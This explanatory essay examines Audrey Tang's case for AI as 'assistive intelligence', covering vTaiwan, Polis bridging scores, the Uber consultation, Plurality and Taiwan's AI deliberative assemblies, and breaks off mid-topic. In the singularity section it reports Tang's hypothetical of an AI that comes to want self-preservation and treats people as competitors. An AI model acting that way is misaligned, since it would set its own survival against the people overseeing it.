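# Audrey Tang's case for AI as assistive intelligence

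## Online deliberation in Taiwan before the term, 2014 to 2019

Audrey Tang, a programmer who became Taiwan's first digital minister, argues that artificial intelligence should be "assistive intelligence" that helps people understand one another and decide together, without deciding for them. *Conversation Networks* (Roy, Lessig and Tang, 2025) applies the idea to public debate and proposes that software organise data and point out patterns while interpretation and moral responsibility stay with people. Much of Tang's evidence comes from Taiwan, where volunteers and officials began using software this way in 2015 to consult the public on new laws.

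Tang had worked on free software for years before entering politics through g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers and activists that started in 2012. According to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, the founders were frustrated by the government's opaque economic plans. They built shadow versions of official websites, with "g0v" in place of "gov" in the address, and filled them with data on what the government was doing.

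In March 2014 students and activists occupied Taiwan's legislature to stop President Ma Ying-jeou's government from rushing through a trade agreement with China. The occupation, known as the Sunflower Movement, lasted more than three weeks, and Tang helped with the livestreams and the protesters' internal network. In a 2023 talk Tang recalled that about twenty civic groups came out of the occupation with one coherent set of demands, and that the cabinet then took Tang on as a young "reverse mentor". Tang joined the cabinet of the next president, Tsai Ing-wen, in October 2016 as a minister without portfolio, with no ministry to run. Tang headed the new Ministry of Digital Affairs from August 2022 to May 2024 and has been an ambassador-at-large since October 2024.

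### How vTaiwan worked

In December 2014 Jaclyn Tsai, then the minister for digital matters, went to a g0v hackathon and proposed a neutral platform for discussing policy. g0v volunteers and the government started vTaiwan in 2015, and Tang traces it to Tsai's proposal in *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, a 2019 New York Times article.

Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) describes a procedure in which anyone could bring an issue to the volunteers' weekly meeting, but the issue advanced only if a government body agreed to take part and a facilitator adopted it. The volunteers then gathered the facts. With a government-affiliated law institute, they published documents in plain language, added a glossary, and sent out questionnaires asking people what they knew about the subject and who else should receive one. For about a month, members of the public could vote on one another's opinions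 and put questions to officials, who had a week to answer.

The main parties and outside experts then met in person, with a livestream and a chat channel for everyone else. Facilitators led such discussions through facts, feelings, interpretations and decisions, in that order. Finally, participants and officials looked for a "rough consensus" and turned it into a draft guideline, regulation or bill for parliament.

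An early case, on the law for closely held companies, went from a first online discussion in February 2015 to a draft act in the legislature in May. Tang explained that the procedure drew its legitimacy from all the domestic parties turning up and agreeing on a working group, and that this did not work with Uber. The volunteers needed a way to hear from a large and hostile crowd, so they used Polis.

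### Polis and the bridging score

Polis is open-source software that Colin Megill and a few friends in Seattle created after the Occupy Wall Street protests. Participants write short statements, ideally with one opinion in each. Other participants see the statements one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement. Tang told MIT Technology Review that this takes away much of the motivation for trolls (*The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, 2018).

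The paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation. Megill is a co-author, so this is the makers' description of their own product. The software puts the votes into a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, using +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes.

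A table of votes on a hundred statements has a hundred dimensions, too many to picture. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the two directions in which the votes vary most and places everyone on a flat map, where people who vote alike appear close together. Neither axis stands for a particular statement, according to the University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation*. A clustering method then divides the map into opinion groups. It tries two to five groups and keeps the number that best combines similarity within groups with difference between them.

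In May 2017 the Taipei Times called Polis "artificial intelligence-powered". That is fair if the term includes finding patterns in votes. The software uses only the votes and does not process language, so it could handle Chinese without any changes.

Once there are groups, Polis can rank statements by something other than the size of the majority. Bridging means ranking a statement by its support across opposed groups and not by its total support. Small and colleagues call their version "group-aware consensus". For each group, take

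(1 + agreements) / (2 + votes)

and multiply the results across all the groups. The fraction estimates how likely a member of the group is to agree. The added 1 and 2 set it at one half when nobody in the group has voted yet, and they keep the first few votes from pushing it to an extreme.

Suppose a conversation has two opposed groups, one of 80 people and one of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

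| | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Agree, everyone | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 76 | 2 | 78% | 77/82 × 3/22 ≈ 0.13 |
| Statement B | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

Statement B scores far higher than statement A, although A has the larger majority. The fractions are multiplied, so no majority can make up for a group that rejects a statement. If none of the 20 agreed, the score would stay below 0.05 even with all 80 in favour. Each vote also counts for more in the small group, where one more agreement would raise B's score by about 7 percent, compared with about 2 percent in the group of 80.

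Small and colleagues rightly present this as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. But a minority gets the extra weight only if the software's clustering identifies it as a group.

### The Uber consultation

Uber arrived in Taiwan in 2013, and taxi drivers fiercely opposed it. The Polis vote on Uber ran from mid-July to mid-August 2015. Organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach men and women from different regions.

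Accounts differ on how many people took part. The organisers' page, g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* (2018), gives more than 4,000, and Small and colleagues give close to 2,000. *Sorting a Public?*, an independent study by Moats and Tseng, reports 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements. Its participant count is the best one to use because the study drew on day-by-day voting records. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained in the analysis.

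The software found four opinion groups on the first day, three on the second and two by the third, roughly for and against Uber. Both groups broadly supported liability insurance, fair regulation and safe rides. They also agreed that the government should use Uber's arrival to improve ordinary taxis. *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* reports 95 percent support for that statement.

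The voting records show that participants were still split into two groups on the last day, although MIT Technology Review wrote that consensus had replaced the divide. The groups did agree on some points, but how much they agreed depended on the wording. Small and colleagues note that the anti-Uber group tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, yet did not dispute that taxi service could improve. Both groups wanted fair regulation but disagreed on whether Uber already had enough of it. A statement can therefore get a high bridging score and still leave the actual dispute for somebody to settle afterwards.

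Moats and Tseng raise a different concern, that the procedure itself may have helped produce the two camps. The prompt asked whether UberX needed to follow the same laws as taxi companies, which invites a yes or no answer. A moderator wrote the first ten statements, and moderators later deleted or reworded many that users submitted. Polis always sorts participants into at least two groups, even when their opinions fall along a spectrum, and participants could see the groups on their screens.

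When Moats and Tseng redrew the data as a network of people and the statements they agreed with, the border between the camps was blurred. Many "anti-Uber" users liked the cheap fares, and many "pro-Uber" users wanted insurance and local rules. The split into two groups also came slightly before the statements turned into plain praise and criticism of the company. Moats and Tseng suspect that the display hardened the camps, but they do not claim to have shown it. Their network leaves out the disagree votes, so it may make opinion look less polarised than it was. Figures from the map's makers give some support to the suspicion, since the map's two dimensions captured 22 and 6.2 percent of the variation in the votes and left out more than 70 percent.

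Much of the outcome therefore depended on people. Organisers framed the question, recruited the voters, and decided which statements were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Officials and stakeholders later worked out what the popular statements would mean as rules. The software placed people on the map, set the number of groups and scored the statements. Current versions also choose which statement each person sees next, which the software did not do in 2015. Small and colleagues concede that the method relies on "benevolent moderators" and that removing statements can introduce bias.

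### From consensus to law

Tang took the results into face-to-face talks with Uber, the taxi drivers and experts. According to g0v, Uber accepted the consensus and the government pledged to put all of it into a new regulation. In Tang's summary, Uber had to pay taxes, display its registration prominently and provide proof of insurance. Uber also wrote positively about the consultation, noting that most participants favoured suitable new rules and that people who had never used the service trusted its safety far less than those who had.

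Moats and Tseng confirm that the transport ministry revised several clauses of the relevant rules. Tang gives the most detailed account of what the law now allows. Tang said that taxis no longer need to be painted yellow and may charge more when demand is high, and that care workers in rural areas can form co-operatives that dispatch rides by app under the same law. Uber became a registered taxi fleet that does not charge less than the metered fare.

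Tang has also said that Uber made this change because of social norms, not because anyone forced it. That is hard to accept as it stands, given the penalties Uber faced. Fortune (2016) reported that by December 2016 Uber had been fined NT$66 million for 465 violations, and that the cabinet was planning to raise the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million. Uber called this "a rushed decision, taken without consultation".

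The company then worked through car-rental firms, until the ministry proposed another rule, 103-1, to restrict the arrangement. Uber's *Service Continues* complains that drivers, rental firms and platforms were left out of the discussions, and mentions that officials had suggested Uber become a taxi dispatcher. Uber had an obvious interest in describing events this way. But the fines are on record, and they suggest that the 2015 consultation supplied many of the terms, while ordinary state pressure was much of the reason Uber met them.

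### The main criticism, and the reply

The government was never obliged to act on what vTaiwan produced. The clearest example is the online sale of alcohol. In spring 2016, after years of deadlock, about 450 people worked out rules within weeks, and the Ma government sent a bill to parliament. The Tsai administration withdrew all pending bills when it took office, and this one never became law. In the 2019 article, as copied on the site of Tang's government office, PDIS, Tang describes citizens coming up with "new regulations for online liquor sales", but these regulations existed only in draft.

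Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to set up vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth" in MIT Technology Review. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, warned of "openwashing", a pretence of transparency, if the government ignored the results. Kao also thought the government should have tried the method on pension and labour reform. Hsu later said that nobody had used the platform for a major decision since 2018 and that legislators did not take it seriously. Beth Noveck, who directs the Governance Lab at New York University and had been one of vTaiwan's prominent supporters, quotes this in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* as confirmation of what she had long feared. She adds that vTaiwan is no exception, citing Madrid's participation website, where one of 28,000 proposals became policy.

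Almost every account, however, cites a success rate that originated with the organisers. According to the g0v page, vTaiwan had handled 26 cases by February 2018, and 80 percent of them had led to "some decisive government action", a phrase it does not define. Noveck (2021) repeated the rate to the US Congress, citing *vTaiwan*, a 2018 paper by Hsiao, Lin, Tang and colleagues. Participedia makes the stronger claim that the government carried out over 80 percent of vTaiwan's proposals. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes the 26 cases as contributions to 26 pieces of legislation. Reasons to be Cheerful, a sympathetic outlet, counts around a dozen laws and regulations.

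The reported figure of 200,000 participants is the size of the mailing list, according to Participedia, which puts individual Polis discussions at between 350 and 2,300 people. Participants chose to take part, and were probably better off and better educated than the average citizen.

The organisers reply that vTaiwan was a prototype. Tang called it "an experiment to prototype a model for consensus generation among large groups", a description Noveck quoted to Congress. On this view, vTaiwan should be judged by what the government adopted from it. Tang says the main task of 2016 and 2017 was to build the method into the state, and that since 2017 each of more than thirty ministries has had a team of participation officers to engage the public.

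The government also runs its own platform, Join, which takes petitions on any subject and has used Polis. Join had nearly five million users in 2018, in a country of 23 million, and The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* later put its reach at more than half the population. When over 10,000 people voted there on a proposal to cane drunk drivers and other offenders, the statements that won general support were about prevention. Alcohol locks for cars were among the ideas then being considered for legislation.

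This answers the charge that the work led nowhere, but not Hsu's point that the process lacks binding force. An agency that agrees to take part in Join must reply point by point to a petition with more than 5,000 signatures, but it may still reject the petition. Wu Min Hsuan, an activist from the Sunflower occupation, told MIT Technology Review that Join was already much more productive than vTaiwan, and that the platform lacked "real power".

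vTaiwan itself carries on without direct government support, according to a case study by the organisation People Powered that *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025) quotes. Volunteers run it, and in December 2024 they used Polis for a round table on how Taiwan should regulate AI.

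## What Tang claims, from a 2020 interview to the book Plurality

Tang was using the phrase "assistive intelligence" by the spring of 2019, nearly four years after the Uber consultation. In an interview on 12 April, Tang compared AI to electricity, which any industry can plug into, and spoke of a "new grid of automated or assistive intelligence". Tang did not yet contrast the two adjectives, but the comparison of AI to a co-pilot already implied the later distinction. Tang imagined construction workers steering heavy machines from a control room while an AI watched them, learned from their decisions and reminded them of dangers they had overlooked. The AI could help in this way before any machine was good enough to replace the workers.

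Tang spoke about assistive AI on 15 June 2019 in a conversation published on SayIt (2019), the site where Tang posts interview transcripts. Tang reported that "we're hearing" that AI must become assistive, because people now give it decision-making roles, and did not claim to have coined the phrase "assistive intelligence". The other speaker was Andre Uhl of the Council on Extended Intelligence, which Tang was joining. Tang discussed three terms. The popular one was "augmented intelligence", which Tang illustrated with an eyeglass and a bicycle, though eyeglasses later became Tang's standard picture of assistive intelligence. "Assistive intelligence" added the requirement that the machine be subservient to people and the planet. Tang praised the council's own term, "extended intelligence", which described machines as catalysts for change in people and society. The council's paper, *The Case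 for Extended Intelligence* (2019), included a warning from the diplomat Amandeep Gill against "leaking agency to software".

By 23 November 2019, Tang was using the phrase to describe government policy. In another interview on SayIt, Tang said Taiwan's strategy rested on "AI as Assistive Intelligence, not artificial intelligence". Tang said the strategy let small and medium-sized firms automate chores without replacing anyone's job, but gave no figures for this.

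The Mandarin version appears in SayIt's *2020-05-15 遠見專訪* (2020), an interview with the Taiwanese magazine Global Views. Tang says the aim is to make sure that AI always remains 輔助式的智能, "intelligence of an assistive kind". When the interviewer asks whether the day's conclusion is that AI is 輔助的智能, Tang compares it with a human assistant who decides your schedule for you and lets out information about you. That assistant has taken over your decisions and broken your confidence, and both faults have counterparts in what Tang later said about glasses. Neither Mandarin phrase is 輔助智慧, which would use the ordinary Taiwanese word for the "intelligence" in AI.

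### Glasses and dogs

Tang worked out the eyeglasses analogy in January 2021 with Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy. In SayIt's *2021 01 27 conversation with richard danzig* (2021), Tang says that glasses are aligned with the wearer's interest in seeing better and do not show pop-up advertisements. When they break, the wearer can take them to a nearby shop or fix them at home without paying enormous licence fees.

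In other interviews, Tang explains the conditions that assistive AI has to meet. The user has to be in charge, so people in a conversation should feel that they steer it, "not your eyeglasses steering the conversation". Faults have to be visible and open to repair. Advertisers must get nothing, because a hearing aid that sold what its owner heard would defeat the purpose of assistive technology, which for Tang is to restore or strengthen human dignity. Tang also criticises AI that runs only on somebody else's computers, pointing out that glasses don't send light to a remote data centre and back before it reaches the eye.

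Tang's example of the last point is a model that drafts emails in Tang's style. In an interview the Ministry of Digital Affairs published, Tang says the model was trained on a personal MacBook and the data stayed there. This is also why Tang, in a talk on the ministry's site, links assistive intelligence with open-source AI, which others can inspect and change.

The analogy between AI and eyeglasses is weakest on faults, because a wearer notices a scratched lens immediately, while a wrong summary can read as smoothly as a correct one. The analogy also uses "transparent" in two senses. People can see through their glasses without knowing any optics, but Tang wants them to be able to see how an AI works.

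A second comparison from the Danzig conversation handles this better. Tang says a dog is an assistive intelligence, although not an artificial one. Tang does not know much about dog psychology but knows people who do, and society has a "ladder of expertise" to turn to when a dog behaves erratically. On this view, the owner need not understand the animal, but must be able to reach someone who does, and there must be a way to get redress.

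When Danzig raised military decisions, Tang accepted that even this has a limit. Dogs and people react within a fraction of a second, so an owner can still intervene. If a system acts much faster, people can "only ask for justice after the fact". Tang agreed that countries would be sane to cap the speed.

### What AI is and what people should build

Tang (2025) wrote in *AI is assistive intelligence, can lead to better democracy*, "I call AI assistive intelligence, like an eyeglass." This is false as a description of AI in general, and Tang has given counterexamples. In the Danzig conversation, Tang also spoke of "authoritarian intelligence", which some people use to enslave others. According to the Taipei Times, Tang told reporters in December 2025 that AI could be steered away from "addictive intelligence" towards the assistive kind. Such steering would be unnecessary if all AI were already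 assistive.

Tang told Danzig, "It all depends on the norm." This is the sounder version of the analogy, because it describes what people should demand of an AI system before they accept it.

Tang also made the factual claim in that conversation that AI in Taiwan is "definitely assistive". Tang's reasons were that the country is democratic and that schoolchildren have fast processors to learn on and are taught to repair AI themselves. Tang pointed to PTT, a popular Taiwanese forum without shareholders or advertisers, whose algorithms go through open-source review. PTT is a good example of the norm in practice. But Tang contrasted it with Facebook, which had to be pressed to disclose political advertising, and Taiwanese people use Facebook too. Learning at school how to inspect a system does not help them much if its owner keeps it closed.

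### Which work to automate

In an interview on SayIt on 3 March 2025, Tang gave a rule for which jobs to hand over to AI. It may take over work between machines, such as a factory worker's task of carrying one machine's output to the next, but may only assist in work between people. In a shorter version, Tang calls this rule "a simple heuristic".

This is because Tang thinks moving things between machines creates little meaning, so a worker who gives it up loses little apart from the wage. In other interviews, Tang draws the same boundary by task, telling people to look for the "trivial" parts of their jobs, which have a well-defined input and output and need precision and speed but not creativity. Tang says that asking AI to replace judgment and creativity would be "very disastrous for the social norm".

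Most jobs contain both kinds of work. Tang's example is a software engineer, who writes code (the machine side) and designs what users will experience (the human side). AI can do the mechanical part and leave more time for design. This works if the two parts can be cleanly separated. But engineers also review one another's code and use it to teach juniors, so a firm that automated the coding could lose some of that review and teaching.

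Translation is a harder test because it is work between people, yet Tang is happy to let machines do it. Tang argues that people already hired translators as a transaction, with little personal connection, so using AI "doesn't necessarily break a human-to-human bond". In an interview on the site of the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang describes an AI that would carry a speaker's intonation and intention into Japanese, so that a native speaker would understand without learning English. This would strengthen the relationship between the speakers but end the one between client and translator. Tang is probably right that most clients would accept that, but applying the rule still required someone to judge which relationship counted.

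The email model raises the same difficulty. It passes every test in the eyeglasses analogy, since Tang trained it, controls it and keeps the data. Yet a letter is a clear case of one person addressing another. The model assists if Tang reads and corrects each draft, but it would replace Tang in the exchange if the drafts went out unread, and the recipient might never know.

### The argument of *Plurality*

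Tang wrote *Plurality* with the economist Glen Weyl, who worked at Microsoft, and a community of contributors. Weyl had already set out the direction in *Why I Am a Pluralist* (2022), which credits Tang among others. In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang look for a path between "techno-libertarianism and centralized AI governance".

Weyl and Tang object to both because they see society differently. Libertarians begin with separate individuals, and planners with a single whole that an expert or a machine could manage. Weyl and Tang think that people belong to many overlapping groups and that these memberships partly make them who they are. In *The Lost Dao*, the chapter on the history of the internet, they argue that governments have had to "homogenize and simplify" institutions because their information systems could not cope with so much variety. Better technology could handle more of that variety,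 so they hope that technology and democracy "can be each other's greatest allies," a line New Public excerpts from the book.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, restates the case for readers with libertarian sympathies. In his review, *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024), he argues that public goods matter more than they used to and on a larger scale, that communication has become abundant, and that the makers of information technology can now keep exercising power through it after handing it over. People who value freedom tend to treat these conditions as exceptions that call for a pragmatic compromise. Buterin is interested in Plurality as a principled view that would treat them as normal.

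Before the book came out, the blog Astral Codex Ten had objected to Weyl's case against technocracy, or rule by technical experts. In *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, a reply to an earlier Weyl essay, the blogger observed that nobody calls himself a technocrat and that people may call the same conduct "evidence-based policy" if they approve of it. In a later comment on the blog, he still saw a "deep definitional disagreement" over the word "technocracy", although both sides believed they had taken it from the political scientist James C. Scott.

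The quarrel is not only about words, since Tang's remarks to Danzig contain a real disagreement.

 

Tang deferred to Taiwan's epidemiologists on pandemic measures and told Danzig so, which shows that Tang does not oppose expertise in general. But Tang said the argument that people should accept self-driving cars because they are safer on average "sounds very authoritarian". In Tang's view, people in a democracy would want to understand such a system, and know whom to hold to account, before they gave it so much power. Someone focused on saving lives would object that the delay kills people if the cars really are safer. Tang's reply is mostly a prediction that familiarity will persuade people when statistics alone will not.

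### What the book takes from Licklider

Weyl and Tang regard J. C. R. Licklider as their forerunner. Licklider was a psychologist who ran the computing office of ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in the early 1960s. In 1960 he proposed "Man-Computer Symbiosis" as an alternative to the young field of artificial intelligence. At ARPA he funded systems that let several people use one large computer directly, as well as Douglas Engelbart's laboratory at Stanford, which invented the mouse. The network that grew out of this work became the internet.

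The history supports the argument against both rivals. AT&T, a private monopoly, dismissed packet switching, which sends data by whatever route is free. France's Minitel, which the state standardised from above, contrasts with the internet, which let many local networks work together. ARPA's researchers agreed on common rules through open "requests for comments". But the same history also shows how much a small group of publicly funded experts can do, which Weyl and Tang do not fully address.

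In 1980 Licklider foresaw two futures for computing. Either companies would monopolise it, leading to surveillance, misinformation and private control of public debate, or society would mobilise to make it serve democracy. He wanted to give the public "the means to enter into the decision-making processes" that would shape its future. Weyl and Tang blame the first outcome on small-government conservatives, who withdrew public money, and on opposition to the Vietnam War, which led Congress to confine ARPA to military research.

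Tang draws on Licklider, but Licklider expected machines to outdo the human brain eventually "in most of the functions we now consider exclusively within its province". He meant symbiosis for the "fairly long interim" before that. Tang wants assistance to remain the rule even where a machine could do the job alone, and Licklider's forecast doesn't support that position.

### Listening at scale

The book's most concrete proposal is in *Augmented Deliberation*. Weyl and Tang argue that broadcasting has become cheap, but "broad listening", in which one person takes in a wide range of views, is still slow and expensive. Conversations among very different people take a long time, and quick ones usually leave most of them out.

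Polis eases this. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, applies the same bridging idea to notes on posts. It places a note's raters on a single line of opinion, which in much of the West corresponds to the political left and right. It then estimates how much of the note's support their positions explain and treats the remainder as the note's quality. X shows the note only if that remainder is high enough.

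Language models could go further by letting people answer in their own words and condensing the answers for others to read. Talk to the City, a project of the AI Objectives Institute, already turns a group's statements into an interactive agent that a user can question. Takahiro Anno, a little-known candidate, used the tool in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, along with an AI avatar that answered voters around the clock, and won over 150,000 votes. Weyl and Tang take this as a sign that the approach can work in elections, but the vote count can't show how much the software, the novelty or Anno's policies each contributed.

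They want these tools for more than consensus. A map of opinion can help people who share an unrecognised view find one another, and a new point of agreement can attract new opposition that cuts across the old camps.

An agent that speaks for a group is hard to reconcile with Tang's rule on work between people, since the user questions a model and the group's members are not there to object. Tang answers this with a scale borrowed from self-driving cars, on which the driver stays responsible at level two and there is no driver at level five. Tang wants "level-two assistive intelligence", in which people first hold a good workshop face to face and then use a model to share what they learned. Conversations among simulated people would be level five, and Tang sees no reason to rush there.

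These chapters make the case for assistive intelligence using the terms "symbiosis," "augmentation" and "broad listening" instead. The label "assistive intelligence" comes from Tang's interviews, which also give the fullest account of how the idea differs from the singularity.

### The contrast with the singularity

Tang often says, "The singularity is near, but plurality is here." In the March 2025 interview, Tang explains the argument behind this line with two cases, and most people could lose in either. In the first, each generation of AI trains the next until one of them wants to preserve itself and comes to see people as competitors. Researchers have not ruled this out, and Tang says that if they still cannot by 2040, it might be better not to go that way. In the second, researchers solve this problem, but one or two people merge with an obedient AI and gain enormous power over everyone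 else.

The second case assumes that only a few would control such a system. Someone who expected wide access would not accept that assumption, and Tang's only argument for it is the cost of the largest models.

Tang's alternative is many small models, each better than people at one thing, such as translating between Mandarin and Japanese, but with almost no knowledge of anything else. Tang wants more responsive steering of AI, not a halt to it. Societies took about ten years to respond to the harm that social media algorithms began to do around 2015, which was too slow.

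The obvious difficulty is that even if one country steers AI carefully, others may not. Tang replies that if those countries rush ahead and come to harm, the rest will learn from it. That is plausible for harms like online fraud, but it does not help with the self-preserving AI of Tang's first case, which would be unlikely to stay within one country's borders.

### Does assistance improve judgment?

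Tang's case would be stronger if people who work with AI also made better decisions. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that combining people and AI improved performance in some cases and reduced it in others.

Tang can accept that some combinations of people and AI perform worse than one of them alone. Tang argues that the meaning of work lies in the relationships people build through it as well as in the output, and that confusing the two is a "categorical error". A test of accuracy does not measure whether people understood one another better or felt that the decision was theirs. This is a good defence when a town is deciding on its own rules, but a much weaker one for a medical scan, where a worse diagnosis harms the patient, who may care little about the doctor's sense of purpose.

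Tang also sometimes makes claims about performance, which experiments can test. Tang told Danzig that anyone with a smartphone and five apps has an immeasurably high IQ, and said in March 2025 that assistive intelligence helps people make decisions together quickly.

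## AI in Taiwan's citizen assemblies and public services, 2023 to 2025

Tang's Ministry of Digital Affairs tested the claim about quick collective decisions by applying it to AI itself. In May 2023 it became a partner of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that organises "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public deliberate on how AI should behave or be governed. According to the ministry's *Alignment Assemblies*, the goal was to reach a public consensus on Taiwan's needs and the risks of AI.

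### The first assemblies, and TAIDE

In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, Tang counted four assemblies by late 2023. The first, in March, used Polis with people who disagreed sharply about how fast to develop AI, and found that both sides worried about deepfakes and election disinformation. In June, about 1,000 Americans ranked competing values, such as honesty and harmlessness, for OpenAI. In October, Anthropic trained a model on principles chosen by members of the public. Tang said this model was as capable as the company's own version and fairer.

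*Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that 403 people cast 8,591 votes on Polis before August 2023. Of those who voted on each statement, 95 percent agreed that AI-generated content should label its sources, and 92 percent agreed that public servants should be trained before using AI at work. Two day-long workshops followed, in Taipei and Tainan, with 95 participants in total. Actors opened the workshops with a play in which an office worker enters AI-made pictures in a photo competition. Each table then discussed one of six topics, including intellectual property, open data and the government's own use of AI.

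Most participants were volunteers from an ideas contest run by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, and over 60 percent worked in digital technology or design. The ministry admits that they did not represent front-line users and that any effect on policy was "yet to be determined".

Tang makes the larger claim that the workshops produced a "collective constitution" for TAIDE, a language model that Taiwan's government funded to give public bodies and local firms one suited to traditional Chinese. Researchers built it by training Meta's downloadable Llama models further on Taiwanese text. Public money and local control fit Tang's idea of assistive intelligence well, but the claim that the workshops shaped the model's behaviour comes from Tang.

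Cofacts volunteers check rumours that members of the public send in, and in 2023 they trained a language model on their past fact-checks. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with Salzburger Nachrichten*, Tang explains that professional manipulators work all week, while the fact-checkers, many of them students, have only their spare time. The model answers first, at any hour, and people can add to the answer later. The risk is that readers may have only the model's reply in the first hours, when a rumour spreads fastest.

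Tang describes a similar division of labour in the cabinet's guideline for public servants, which encourages them to use generative AI but requires it to be "assistive, not automated". If the work involves personal data, the model has to run offline.

### The assembly of March 2024

In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Tang describes opening Facebook in March 2024 and seeing a deepfake of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, offering investment advice in Mandarin. According to Tang, 200,000 text messages then went out asking citizens what to do, 447 people deliberated in groups of ten, new laws won "unanimous parliamentary support" within months, and scam advertisements were "gone" by 2025.

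The official records match the numbers given for the assembly, but not the rest of the account. The main record, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, shows that experts were already reviewing the reading material on 6 February, so the advertisement Tang saw in March did not prompt the event. The assembly also covered more than scams. Participants discussed whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision, and how large platforms should use AI to analyse threats to reliable information, help users and raise standards.

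The texts came from 111, the government's official number, and drew 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of under 1 percent. On 23 March, 447 people attended both online sessions in 44 rooms, including 12 rooms for people in digital work. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that 436 completed the surveys before and after. These figures are more reliable than the "more than 450" participants Tang has cited elsewhere.

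Tang also says the group mirrored the population by age, education, region and occupation. The organisers did match it by age, gender and region, although nobody from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part. The group did not mirror the population by education, since 88 percent of participants had at least a college degree. About 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for 54 percent. The organisers had also planned to recruit around 50 digital professionals through companies and online networks, outside the random sample.

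### What the software did

The rooms ran on Stanford University's own platform, according to *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from the university's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The Ministry of Digital Affairs said the software put people into groups, queued the speakers, limited their time, encouraged quiet members to talk and screened out inappropriate language. It also captioned and transcribed the discussion as people spoke.

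People handled the rest of the process. A university team, advised by seven experts, wrote the briefing booklet with arguments for and against each proposal. Two short videos introduced the subject. Each room agreed on questions for a panel of eight specialists, and participants then gave their views in a private survey. The university team analysed the results, and the organisers condensed the rooms' questions into ten concerns, such as how to fine a foreign company and whether fines would be smaller than the profits from breaking the rules.

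This is the "level-two" assistance that Tang prefers, in which people remain responsible for the outcome. Tang says "AI only facilitates" and that participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could move up. According to the official account, however, participants sent up questions from their rooms, while the organisers had drafted the policy options in advance. The participants' influence therefore came more from judging the options than from devising them.

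Handing out speaking turns affects who gets heard. Participants rated the platform 8.12 out of 10 for equal participation, 7.56 for considering opposing views and 7.04 for covering the important aspects of the topic.

### Opinions before and after

The surveys show less movement towards regulation than Tang's account might suggest. The table gives the share of participants who agreed with some of the proposals. The earlier figures are derived from the changes the Ministry of Digital Affairs reports.

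| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms it | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Platforms should detect and label AI-generated posts | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

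Support was very high before the deliberation and mostly slipped afterwards. With 436 participants, changes of two or three points may be chance. Support for disclosing algorithms fell too sharply to be chance, and this is the clearest sign that the discussion changed minds. Perhaps participants came to think that scammers would use the information too.

Large majorities wanted both the platforms and the government to bear "primary responsibility", so the assembly did not settle the first question on its agenda. The share of participants who saw AI as good for their personal lives rose by 14.6 points, and the share who saw harm in daily life rose by 18.8. Trust in the ministry rose by about nine points. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of these changes came from talking with strangers and how much from the booklet, the experts or answering the same questions twice.

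### From the assembly to the fraud law

On 17 April the Ministry of Digital Affairs raised the concerns with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The ministry said all four were open to letting Taiwan's new AI evaluation centre test their language models, and that Meta and OpenAI had tentatively agreed. Meanwhile, the cabinet was preparing the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act.

Some of what Tang credits to the assembly was under way before it met. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' 2023 *Conversation with Lawrence Lessig, Ching-Yi Liu and Isabel Hou*, Tang describes a law already in force that made a platform liable for a victim's losses if it had ignored a warning about a fake investment advertisement. Days before the assembly, in the ministry's *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*, Tang said that identity checks would extend to all advertisements that year. Facebook had accepted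 these checks for political advertisements in 2019. Tang planned to send the assembly's results to the responsible department with the message that "this is what the people across parties already want".

The assembly gave public backing to a plan it did not originate. That is still useful to a government that is about to regulate online speech and expects accusations of censorship, but the backing covered some measures better than others. The survey asked about fines and labels for AI-generated content, and the results do not show a vote on compensation for victims or on slowing a platform's traffic.

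Parliament passed the Act in July 2024. The Ministry of Justice's *打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章* (2024) thanks all legislators for their strong support, which suggests agreement across parties but does not establish that the vote was unanimous. Shan's *Legislature passes stiffer jail, fine for deepfake fraud* reports a unanimous vote on an earlier amendment that raised prison terms for deepfake fraud, and Tang may have been thinking of that vote.

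The Presidential Office Gazette has the text of the Act, and the three measures that Tang's accounts emphasise fared differently.

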